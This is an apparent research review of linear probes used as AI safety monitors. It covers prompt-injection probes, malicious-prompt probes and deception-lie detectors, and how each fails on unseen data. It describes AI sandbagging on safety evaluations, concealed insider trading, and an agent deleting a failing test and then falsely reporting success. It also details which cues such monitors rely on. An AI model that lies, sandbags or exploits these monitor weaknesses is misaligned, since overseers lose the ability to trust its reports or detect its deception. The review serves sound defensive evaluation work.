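A developer would like to know how many attacks the probe will detect in a dataset that nobody has tested yet. Fomin does not estimate this, but the published results allow a rough calculation. The detection rates on the six all-malicious datasets are 90.8%, 42.8%, 98.9%, 71.4%, 79.4% and 55.8%. Their mean is 73.2 and their standard deviation $s$ is 21.2. If a seventh dataset came from the same population, and detection rates roughly followed a bell curve, the 95% prediction interval would be

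$$\bar{x} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{K}} = 73.2 \pm 2.57 \times 21.2 \times 1.08 = 73.2 \pm 58.8,$$

where $K$ is 6 and $t$ is the usual multiplier for six observations. The interval runs from about 14% to the ceiling of 100%.

Fomin's published 95% interval for the pooled AUROC, 0.911 to 0.915, is so narrow because it does not account for variation in results between domains. The published standard error for PACS has the same problem.

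In *Latent Undertow*, a paper mainly about typos, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with a larger collection of 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets, including all 18 of Fomin's. They compared five kinds of probe. One is linear and uses the last token of the user's message, another uses the average of the last 16 tokens, and the other three pool the whole message by averaging, by attention or by taking maxima. In-distribution AUROC was 0.998. When a dataset was left out of training, AUROC on it averaged between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the probe, over the seven datasets with both malicious and benign prompts.

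The table gives the percentage of prompts classified correctly at a threshold of 0.5. BIPIA and AgentDojo include a few harmless prompts.

| Left-out dataset | Contents | Fomin, linear probe | David and colleagues, linear probe | David and colleagues, range over five probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 42.8 | 43.0 | 43.0–68.2 |
| LLMail | Attacks in emails | 71.4 | 79.0 | 22.4–79.0 |
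| BIPIA | Attacks in emails, code and tables | 63.1 | 40.4 | 32.9–58.5 |
| InjecAgent | Attacks in tool outputs | 98.9 | 100.0 | 6.6–100.0 |
| AgentDojo | Attacks on agents | not tested | 21.7 | 21.7–84.0 |
| OpenOrca | Harmless instructions | 98.0 | 60.9 | 60.9–96.2 |
| xLAM | Harmless tool use | not tested | 7.3 | 0.2–99.9 |
| APIGen-MT | Harmless tool use | not tested | 0.4 | 0.0–2.9 |

The result on AgentDojo, the only large new attack dataset, fell near the bottom of the interval calculated from Fomin's six datasets. The linear probe's false-positive rate on OpenOrca was 39%, compared with 2% in Fomin's study, even though both probes used the same layer and token of the same model. The two studies used different training data mixtures and optimizers, and a developer could easily change either between versions of a monitor.

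The loss was greater at stricter thresholds. At a 1% false-positive rate, the linear probe's detection rate fell from 97.4% in-distribution to an average of 38.9% on left-out datasets, and the best of the five probes reached 46.3%. These figures are generous because David and colleagues reset the threshold for each left-out dataset using its own harmless prompts. Detection rates on individual datasets ranged from 0.5% on AgentDojo to 93.5% on SafeGuard, but AgentDojo has only about 50 harmless prompts, too few to set a threshold precisely for a 1% false-positive rate.

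Some of the high scores are less impressive than they look. David and colleagues list the same source repository for two of their Python datasets, so when they left one out, the other stayed in training. All five probes classified at least 99% of each dataset correctly. In Fomin's collection, 10.5% of prompts are exact duplicates across datasets, and all of these duplicates are harmless prompts.

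The replication is also not independent, since all three of its authors, including Fomin, are at Zenity. But in *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) of Yonsei University found a gap of similar size with different data. They tested nine models on seven safety benchmarks and chose each probe's layer using only its training data. The average AUROC of the best single-layer probe fell from 0.941 to 0.842 when they left the test benchmark out of training. For individual benchmarks, it ranged from 0.751 on ToxicChat, which contains real user conversations, to 0.975 on XSTest.

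### Recognizing the dataset instead of the attack

In Fomin's collection, a prompt's source nearly determines its label. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts, and five contain only harmless ones. By Fomin's counts, always guessing the more common class in a prompt's dataset would be right 90% of the time. In the Mosscap dataset, every prompt comes with the same system message, which tells the model to guard the password "LIGHTHOUSE". A probe that has learned to recognize this message will do very well on new Mosscap prompts, even if it has learned nothing about password theft.

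Fomin trained a classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. Using the same final-layer activations as the probe, it was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. Its accuracy rose to 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an activation vector as a small number of active features, many of which people can interpret. These results show that a probe could use dataset identity as a shortcut, but not that it does.

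The results on tool use are more direct evidence. Fomin's probe detected 98.9% of InjecAgent, but InjecAgent contains only attacks, so a probe that flagged every conversation with a tool call would score 100%. The linear probe in the replication nearly did this, flagging all of InjecAgent, 92.7% of the harmless xLAM prompts and 99.6% of the harmless APIGen-MT conversations. The probe that pools by maxima made the opposite error, passing 99.9% of xLAM but catching only 6.6% of InjecAgent. A high detection rate on an all-malicious dataset therefore means little until the developer has also tested the probe on harmless prompts in the same format.

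Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, had already tested for shortcuts by editing prompts. They trained each probe on one harmless and one malicious dataset, so a probe could use any difference between the two as a shortcut. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same two datasets, but a Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on Alpaca (harmless) and BeaverTailsEval (malicious) detected 41.7% of AdvBench and 29.0% of HarmBench. Fomin's probes for the same model, each trained on 16 datasets, detected 90.8% and 42.8%. The studies differ in other ways, but more varied training data seems to have helped much more on AdvBench than on HarmBench.

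Wang and colleagues made the edited prompts by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A Llama probe trained with AdvBench as its malicious dataset flagged 79% of the harmless rewrites of AdvBench. When GPT-4o also paraphrased the rewrites, the probe flagged only 4%, so it was evidently reacting to AdvBench's phrasing. Probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

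Wang and colleagues also asked the language models directly whether prompts were harmful, and the models classified at least 96% of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts correctly. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use that understanding. This is plausible, but they did not report how the models classified the rewritten prompts that had revealed the probes' weakness.

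Fomin tried to identify the individual features that act as shortcuts, using probes trained on the autoencoder's features. If feature $j$ has weight $w_j$ in the probe trained on all datasets, and weight $w_j^{(-i)}$ in the probe trained without dataset $i$, its retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.4 when the developer removes Mosscap from the training data, and changes less when any other dataset is removed, its retention is 0.2. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features on each model, 14 were shortcuts on Llama and 22 on Gemma. The Llama count would be 7 with a cutoff of 0.3 and 28 with a cutoff of 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts fired considerably more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so a simple check of firing rates would have missed them.

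However, removing all 14 features barely changed the result. The average AUROC over the left-out datasets with both classes went from 0.867 to 0.866, although AUROC rose by 2.8 points on one dataset and fell by 2.4 on another. Fomin attributes this to other features carrying the same information, and explicitly does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. A feature can also have low retention without being a shortcut. For instance, when two features are near duplicates, small changes in the training data can move weight from one to the other. Retention is useful for finding features worth inspecting, but it doesn't explain the 8.4-point gap.

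### Seven remedies and two later attempts

Fomin tried seven ways to make the probes less dependent on particular datasets, six on Llama and one on Gemma. The table gives the change in accuracy on a dataset left out of training.

| Remedy | Change, in points |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
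| Weight each prompt by the inverse of its dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Give each attack category equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Set the identified shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

These are changes in accuracy, so they are not strictly comparable with a gap in AUROC, but all of them are too small for the difference in metric to matter. Fomin describes the tuning as reasonable but not exhaustive. The outcome resembles DomainBed's.

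The most informative failure was removing the 16 directions that identify datasets, which raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions changed average accuracy by only 0.02 points, so the directions that identify datasets also carry some of the information that identifies attacks. This is expected if certain attacks occur in only one dataset. No method can determine from such data whether a feature belongs to the attack or to the dataset, and the only sure way to find out is to collect the same attack from other sources.

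Two later studies had more success with changes to the probe itself. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify the input, and applied the probe at the end of that instruction. The system then discards the instruction, so the reply to the user is unaffected. On datasets left out of training, this raised average AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B. Asking for a meaningless choice between "A" and "B" raised AUROC about as much. At a 1% false-positive rate, though, naming the classes "malicious" and "benign" raised the Llama probe's average detection rate from 31% to 51%, while "A" and "B" lowered it to 23%.

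The probe still misses about half the attacks at that threshold. David and Fomin also ranked each left-out malicious dataset against one shared pool of harmless prompts, drawn mostly from other datasets, so differences in style between datasets can still raise or lower the score. David and Fomin do not claim that the instruction removes the gap.

Sim and Park compared two ways of choosing a probe's direction: the usual fitted boundary, and the difference between the average malicious activation and the average harmless one. Combining scores from all layers, they got an in-distribution AUROC of 0.954 with fitted boundaries and 0.911 with differences of averages. With a benchmark left out of training, both methods scored 0.889. The simpler method loses less because it fits small differences between training datasets less closely.

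Fomin tested a related method, which measures the distance to each class's average, and found it 5.8 points less accurate than logistic regression. It did worse on BIPIA and LLMail but better on all five harmless datasets. Simply flagging fewer prompts at a threshold of 0.5 would produce this pattern, so the result doesn't contradict Sim and Park's.

### Leaving out a whole category of attack

A new dataset may contain familiar attacks in a new style, or attacks of a kind the probe has never seen. Fomin tested the second case by leaving out all the datasets in a category together. Overall accuracy was 2.6 points lower than when leaving out one dataset at a time, and pooled AUROC was 2.8 points lower.

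Almost all of the decline was in direct harmful requests, where detection fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Accuracy fell by only one point on jailbreaks and by less than one on hidden instructions. AdvBench and HarmBench, the two datasets of harmful requests, produce similar activations, so when Fomin left out only one of them, the probe could still learn about such requests from the other.

The small drop for jailbreaks may be misleading. Fomin left two jailbreak datasets out of training, but the mixed datasets that remained also contain jailbreaks, so the probe was still trained on that type of attack. A clean test would require labelling every prompt by attack type and removing the tested type from all the training data.

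Leaving more datasets out of training doesn't always make the test harder. Accuracy on LLMail rose by 9.9 points when BIPIA and InjecAgent were also left out. Knowing the category of a future attack doesn't help much in predicting its detection rate, since AdvBench and HarmBench belong to the same category and their detection rates differ by 48 points.

### How the left-out data affect the choice of layer

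Fomin tested seven combinations of layer and token on Llama. For the main results, Fomin used the final layer, layer 31, because it is a standard choice, although layer 27 did slightly better (82.3% against 81.8%). For the other three models, Fomin picked the combination with the best accuracy on the left-out datasets. This oracle selection probably makes the gaps for those models look somewhat smaller than they are.

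The combination of layer and token position that looks best depends on whether the average weights prompts or datasets equally. Over all prompts, accuracy at layer 31 is 81.8% at the last token of the user's message and 78.9% at the last token before the reply. If each of the 17 datasets counts equally, the last token before the reply is slightly ahead, at 80.9% against 80.6%, and it does better on 11 of them. The last token of the user's message leads in the prompt-weighted average because of LLMail, a large dataset on which accuracy is 71% at that position and 29% at the last token before the reply.

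The choice of layer can also depend on a single dataset. Accuracy on BIPIA is 63.1% at layer 31, 14.2% at layer 25 and 7.4% at layer 19. Without BIPIA, Fomin's figures imply an average accuracy of about 85%, 84% and 82% at those layers. A developer who didn't test on BIPIA would have seen little reason to avoid layer 19, and could have deployed a probe that misses nearly all attacks of the kind BIPIA contains.

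Other studies differ on which layers transfer best. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested probes that estimate a model's uncertainty. It reports that most layers performed similarly in-distribution, but under larger shifts, early and final layers lost the most performance and middle layers lost the least. Wang and colleagues trained probes on the first, middle and last layers and tested them on AdvBench. The middle layer did best for Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-14B, and the last layer for Llama-3.1-8B.

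*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) measured how much it helps to see the shifted data before choosing a probe's layer. The researchers trained probes on medical statements in textbook language and tested them on other styles of language. The average drop in AUROC was 0.095 when they picked the best layer for each style, and 0.160 when they picked one layer using textbook data alone.

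Probe developers can avoid this bias with leave-one-domain-out selection. For Fomin's 17 datasets and seven combinations, that would mean training 952 more probes, one per combination for each pair of datasets. Each probe takes minutes to train.

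## Deception probes tested on new kinds of lying

Unlike malicious-prompt probes, which classify text from users or tools, deception probes classify the model's own answers. They should raise an alarm when the model asserts something it believes to be false. Natural examples are scarce, so researchers usually train the probes on lies they have instructed a model to tell. For testing, they hold out a kind of behaviour rather than a dataset, namely lies that arise in some other way.

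### From instructed lies to longer scenarios

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) set the pattern for later work. Each training pair combines one factual statement with two system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other a deceptive person. The researchers insert the same reply after both prompts, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal, and label each copy only by the prompt that preceded it. They discard the activations of the reply's last five tokens, so the probe is trained on activations from "The blue whale is the" but not from the word that makes the statement true or false. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains that this forces the probe to rely on the intention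 that the system prompt creates.

For the tests, the model wrote its own answers in longer scenarios. In one, it acted as a trading agent that used an insider tip and then reported to its manager. In another, it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on both. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also set a threshold meant to flag 1% of answers to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and reported that at that threshold the probe caught 96% of the lies in a set of role-playing scenarios.

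The 96% detection rate depended on how the threshold was set. A probe's score for an answer is the mean over its tokens, so the threshold should be the score that 1% of Alpaca answers exceed. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that the released code instead pooled the tokens of all answers and used the score that 1% of tokens exceed. When they corrected this, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

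The two methods can disagree when answers vary in length. Suppose 98 of 100 harmless answers have 200 tokens each and score low throughout, while two have five tokens each and score high. Only 10 of the 19,610 tokens score high, too few to affect the pooled threshold. But the two short answers are 2% of all answers, so a threshold that flags only 1% of answers has to be much higher.

Even a correctly set threshold gives the intended false-positive rate only on traffic like Alpaca. The probe sometimes flagged completely honest answers. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) lists deception-related scenarios among the shortcuts such probes have learned, so an honest answer in a conversation about deception can raise an alarm. Natarajan and colleagues also cite follow-up work by Parrack and colleagues (2025), in which the probes often flagged fiction writing and role-play.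 An operator whose users write a lot of fiction should expect a false-positive rate well above 1%.

The good rankings also did not carry over to every model and kind of lie. Natarajan and colleagues trained the same type of probe on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, and tested it on ten datasets. The AUROC averaged 0.689. It was 0.984 on a game in which the model is openly prompted to lie, but only 0.518 on sandbagging. It was 0.374, worse than chance, on one part of MASK, a benchmark in which a model is asked for its belief and then pressured to say something else.

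### Liars' Bench and the probe trained on it

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench* to test detectors on many kinds of lie. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest answers written by four open-weight models. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when nothing pushes it to lie.

In five of the datasets, the prompt gives the model a reason to lie. Depending on the dataset, the model follows an instruction to deceive, tries to convince someone in a game, conceals insider trading, picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question, or denies knowing the answer to one. The other two datasets use models fine-tuned to lie. One kind has information about the user's gender but denies knowing it, and the other answers falsely when a trigger appears in the prompt.

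Probes trained on instruction pairs were near chance on most of the datasets at the 1% Alpaca threshold. Denials of knowledge were the hardest lies to detect. The benchmark's probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on them, so it usually scored honest answers higher than lies. Reversing its sign would give 0.88, but a developer would need labelled lies of this kind to know to do that. Al Zami and colleagues trained the same sort of probe at the model's middle layer. It usually scored the denials higher than honest answers, but flagged none of them at the Alpaca threshold.

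Kretschmar and colleagues also trained a probe on the benchmark itself to estimate the best achievable result. It was the only one of their detectors that caught the denials of knowledge. Natarajan and colleagues similarly trained on 80% of each of their ten datasets and tested on the rest, getting an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate lies from honest answers within a dataset.

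A probe trained on the benchmark can learn the benchmark's shortcuts. In 125 of Llama's 139 lies in the denied-knowledge dataset, the model claims not to know the answer. Al Zami and colleagues found that checking for such a denial, without using any activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916. A high ceiling therefore shows that the activations are informative, but not that they contain a general signal of lying, because a probe could reach it by recognizing a phrase.

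To avoid fitting a probe to one dataset's quirks, Al Zami and colleagues had the models play deceptive and honest characters. They averaged the activations for each character $p$ into a vector $v_p$ and took the difference between the deceptive group $D$ and the honest group $H$:

$$d = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p\in D} v_p - \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p\in H} v_p.$$

An answer's score is how far its activation lies along $d$, which is built without any benchmark examples. On three of the four models, $d$ transferred between datasets better than probes trained on a single dataset, but it failed on Qwen. Probes trained on more varied data did about as well as $d$, however. Leaving aside the denied-knowledge dataset, a Llama probe trained on all the other datasets together matched the character-based direction at about 0.92.

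The character-based direction also responded to wording. Among Llama's answers to the hazardous questions, 78 lies and 112 honest answers are the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." The direction distinguished these lies from the honest answers no better than random directions did. Al Zami and colleagues then built a second direction from 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, inserting the same denials after all of them. This second direction separated the identical sentences on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth.

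Even when replies are identical, the questions before them can help reveal which replies are lies. EleutherAI, an open research group, took 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and attached the same denial of knowing the answer to each. Three other language models, reading only the text, separated the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. A small judge model's ability to answer the question was a better predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.82. A detector can therefore catch this kind of lie by estimating how hard the question is, which is reasonable for denials of general knowledge but useless for lies about the model's own goals.

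None of these directions would work as an alarm that must rarely flag honest answers. Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds separately for each dataset so that 1% of its honest answers were flagged, which makes the test easier than deployment would be. Even so, none of the six detectors they tested this way caught half of the lies on any model.

### A competition with hidden test sets

In July 2026, nineteen teams competed in Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a lie-detection contest with a black-box and a white-box track. Teams could submit detectors every 30 minutes and see their scores on two validation datasets, so they could tune to those datasets. The final ranking used mean AUROC on ten datasets they had not seen.

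Al Zami and colleagues report that the winner of the white-box track scored the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript. Their own detector, which combined the character-based and knowledge directions, would have placed 16th of 30, behind a probe trained on labelled lies.

EleutherAI, which led the validation leaderboard for most of the month, used a similar idea. It showed the suspect model its own conversation as if a third party had requested an audit. It then asked whether the last reply was honest and compared the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no". It combined this result with the verdict of a separate judge model. A linear probe contributed only when the conversation included tool use and the judge found no factual claims to check. The white-box entry had a mean validation AUROC of 0.945, against 0.926 for the team's black-box entry, so access to the model's internals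 added little.

Probe performance varied widely across models and datasets. The organisers' baseline probe had an AUROC of 0.950 for Qwen, 0.812 for Gemma and 0.475 for Nemotron on the first validation dataset, and 0.617, 0.464 and 0.548 respectively on the second. EleutherAI later ran five of its own linear probes on a larger collection of deception datasets, and each scored significantly below chance on at least one dataset.

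Black-box judges may have done well partly because many of the lies in the contest were false statements about geography or history, which a judge can check against its own knowledge. EleutherAI expects judges to do worse on omissions and distorted reports in long tasks, where no single sentence is clearly false.

### Changing the subject, the style or the kind of lie

Three studies each changed something different between training and test. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) changed the subject of the lie, and *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) changed the writing style. Both used linear probes. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) changed the kind of lie. It used copies of Gemma 3 fine-tuned to answer whether the model had lied, rather than probes.

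| What changed | Study | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Nyoma | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Style, Gemma 3 4B | Kumar | 0.998 | 0.759 |
| Style, Gemma 3 27B | Kumar | 1.000 | 0.485 |
| Style, Gemma 3 27B, after training on four other styles | Kumar | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Kind of lie | Hopkins and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.70–0.75 |

Nyoma trained probes on lies about 12 facts from geography, science or history, then tested each probe on the other two subjects. All six tests gave a perfect score of 1.0. But every lie followed a prompt that began by proposing a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A probe that detects the fiction game will get the same score on any subject, even if it can't detect lying. Nyoma acknowledges this and suggests training on one format of lie and testing on another. A matched negative for these lies would be an honest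 answer given inside the same fiction game.

Another of Nyoma's experiments does change the format of the lie. Nyoma first moved a probe from one model family to two others, using a representation that can be compared across models, and got a mean AUROC of 0.933. The mean fell to 0.821 when the format changed as well. This is much better than chance, but the perfect scores across subjects did not predict the drop.

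Kumar trained probes on neutrally worded factual answers that models gave under honest and deceptive system prompts, then tested them on eight other styles, including pirate talk, Shakespearean English, slang and sarcasm. The probe on the largest model did worst, scoring at about chance. Adding four of the styles to the training data nearly restored the original score on the other four. The probes failed because their training data were too narrow, so a developer who expects varied styles can easily fix the problem by training on some of them.

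However, the new styles still contrasted an instruction to be honest with an instruction to lie. In 29% to 41% of the cases labelled deceptive, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction to lie, and according to Kumar's analysis these cases made no difference to the AUROC. The probe therefore seems to detect the instruction rather than the lie. It still failed to transfer between Kumar's datasets, which also included role-play and MASK, even when applied at the layer that worked best for the new dataset.

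Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 answers in 12 settings designed to make models lie, and trained detectors on half the kinds of lie. On new kinds, the fine-tuned detectors barely beat asking the same model whether an answer was a lie. Combining more datasets did not help, and most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples. Adding styles worked for Kumar because the instruction to lie stayed the same, but a new kind of lie may not share a cue like that with the old ones.

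The exceptions support this explanation. A detector trained on models that denied being able to draw with text characters worked well on models that deliberately played bad chess, and both cases involve claims of inability. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their own categories of lie did. Developers can therefore make tests harder by holding out the kinds of lie that look least like the training data.

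It may also be possible to remove some surface features from a probe. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* divides activations into components and uses a language model to judge from examples which ones describe a general form of deception. Training a probe on just those components closed 78% of the gap to an oracle on insider-trading reports, but only 25% on sandbagging.

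### One general probe or several targeted ones

If different kinds of lie have little in common, a developer could train a separate probe for each. Natarajan and colleagues first trained 2,000 probes to find out which choices affect performance. The wording of the honest and deceptive system prompts explained 70.6% of the variance, while the layer explained 2.7% and the choice of factual statements 2.5%. They then wrote prompt pairs for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure.

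The original probe's average AUROC over ten datasets was 0.689. The best single replacement, chosen using 50 examples each from three of these datasets, raised it to 0.721. Choosing the best targeted probe separately for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The largest gain was on MASK's known facts, where the prompts about lying under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697.

The 0.797 comes from oracle selection, and Natarajan and colleagues call it a ceiling. In another experiment, with synthetic data, they matched probes to kinds of deception in advance, and the targeted probe often beat the original. This is better evidence, but synthetic lies written to fit a category probably resemble the prompts for that category more closely than real lies would.

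Running many probes takes little compute, but their false alarms add up. If 16 probes each flag a different 1% of honest answers, together they flag 16%. To keep the total at 1%, each probe can flag only about 0.06%, and detection rates fall at such strict thresholds. This problem is much smaller for a company worried about one specific lie, such as an agent hiding its mistakes, than for someone looking for unknown forms of deception.

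Using the same material to train one general probe has not worked reliably. Cooney and colleagues trained probes on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied pairs and tested them on prompted lies from 31 models. Median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers passed, fell from 0.84 to 0.81. It rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen 3.5 27B, so a developer would have to test again even when upgrading between similar models.

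### Establishing that a test case is a lie

All these scores depend on the answers labelled as lies really being lies. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. Their main concern is strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Chughtai also co-wrote the original paper on the instruction-pair probe.

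Some apparent deception may be a reflex. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned to do so whenever it sees the name, without trying to mislead anyone. If a test mixes reflexes with strategic lies, a low score might mean only that the probe doesn't detect the reflexes. To tell reflexes from strategic lies, researchers have to vary what the model believes about its listener and see whether its behaviour changes.

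Role-play causes a different problem. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and gaze. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The model may have been writing fiction that it assumed the reader would recognize as fiction. It is unclear whether fiction should count as lying, even under a broader definition that covers anything the speaker believes to be false, whether or not they intend to mislead.

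A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini abandon the claim. If Gemini had come to believe it, the answer "I am Qwen" was wrong but honest. Comparing that answer with what Gemini says in an ordinary conversation would mislabel it as a lie.

Cooney and colleagues tried to build cases with stronger evidence of what the model believes. They fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to produce 13 models that each hid something. Some knew the user's gender and denied it, and others deliberately did badly at mathematics in English. The researchers kept only answers in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also checked whether the belief affected behaviour outside the training data. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman should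 choose feminine endings when translating a sentence into French. On such tasks, the gender models based on Qwen 3.6 acted on the belief 78% of the time.

The table compares median results on prompted lies with results on these fine-tuned models. The "did you lie?" probe reads the activations when the model answers that question about its previous message. The unrelated-questions classifier uses the model's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" to 50 other questions.

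| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, fine-tuned | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The instruction-pair probe still ranked lies above honest answers more often than chance, but its threshold barely separated the two. If its false-positive rate had stayed at the intended 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean it caught only 5% of the lies.

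Fine-tuned models differ from the prompted ones in both how they came to lie and what they lie about. To separate the two, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model a system prompt with the same secret about the user's gender. The instruction-pair probe was also at chance on this model, so the new kind of lie was enough to make it fail. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted secret, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop on the fine-tuned models. Separating the two changes this way takes little extra work and lets a developer see which one to add to the training data.

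A language model that read both the reasoning and the answers did best on the fine-tuned models, scoring 0.82. But this detector had an advantage, because the researchers had selected the cases by looking for the hidden belief in that same reasoning. They describe the problem as circular, since proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says already requires a lie detector that works in at least one setting. The test excludes lies that leave no trace in the reasoning or in other behaviour.

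Label errors also affect less ambitious datasets. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to recheck the labels in the Liars' Bench dataset of wrong answers to hazardous questions. The model's labels differed from the originals for 34% of the Llama answers labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest, partly because the original answer key contains many mistakes. If all the answers wrongly labelled as lies according to the recheck were in fact honest, a perfect detector would appear to miss about a third of the lies. Hopkins and colleagues changed about a quarter of their labels after a similar review.

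Asking a model whether it has a hidden behaviour doesn't settle whether it does. The standard Llama-3.3-70B, which many of these studies use, confessed to hidden behaviours it had never been trained to have in 17.5% to 20% of its answers to questions about them, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%.

Smith and colleagues see more promise in agents, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. If a coding agent deletes a failing test and then reports that all tests passed, the log is evidence that the report was misleading. Researchers would still need experiments to establish whether the agent meant to mislead anyone or had merely learned that such reports earn approval.

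## Prompt-injection probes tested against attack-free copies of the same conversation

AI agents call tools that return emails, files, web pages and other text the user did not write. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker inserts a request into that text, such as an order to send money, and the agent may carry it out. Kale and Vishwanath tested probes meant to flag when an agent has just read an injection. They compared each conversation containing an attack with an attack-free copy, which shows whether a probe detects the injection itself or only the circumstances in which injections arrive.

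### A test that seven numbers can pass

The conversations come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a bank, an office workspace, Slack and a travel-booking service. Each application has user tasks ("pay my bill") and attacker tasks ("send money to this account"). Kale and Vishwanath ran six open models (8 to 31 billion parameters) on every pair of user task and attacker task. They used six templates to word the injections and added runs without any injection, for about 23,000 runs per model.

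The standard test for such probes follows *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It labels each moment when the agent is about to act as positive if the latest tool output contains an injection. The negatives are the other such moments in the same attacked runs. Dong and colleagues trained on eight combinations of application, attack template and system prompt, and tested on 16 combinations in which all three were new. Across eight models, the AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979, but these figures are for the layer that did best on the held-out combinations (oracle selection). They also measured reliance on shortcuts by the gap between training and held-out AUROC, which narrowed as the training set grew.

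That gap can only reveal shortcuts that stop working on the held-out data. In AgentDojo, an injection always arrives in a tool output, so the start of a run, when the agent has read only its user's request, is always a negative example. Injections also usually make the tool output longer. Both cues work in every application and with every template, so a probe could rely on them and still perform just as well on the held-out combinations.

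To measure how informative these cues are, Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers that describe the conversation, without using activations. Four describe position: the step number, the number of messages, the number of tool outputs, and whether the latest message is a tool output. The other three are the lengths of the prompt, the newest tool output, and all tool output so far. This classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it had trained on and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones, while the probes scored 0.97 to 1.00. With only the position numbers, the AUROC was 0.80 to 0.86.

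The idea of a metadata-only baseline came from *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026), which studied a single model browsing websites. For injections in the text of a page, a baseline that used four numbers had a perfect AUROC, while the probe scored 0.705 and 0.771. The perfect score was inevitable because one of the numbers was the increase in prompt length over the clean version of the same step. A deployed monitor could not calculate this increase because it has no clean version to compare with.

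For injections displayed as an on-screen banner, where length is almost no clue to an attack, the probe's AUROC was 0.998. It was also 0.998 for banners of scrambled letters, which the probe did not distinguish from real attacks (0.489). The probe tended to rank real attacks above harmless instructions in the same kind of banner (0.718), so the meaning of the text may have mattered a little. With only 20 test runs, these comparisons are rough.

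### Five versions of one moment

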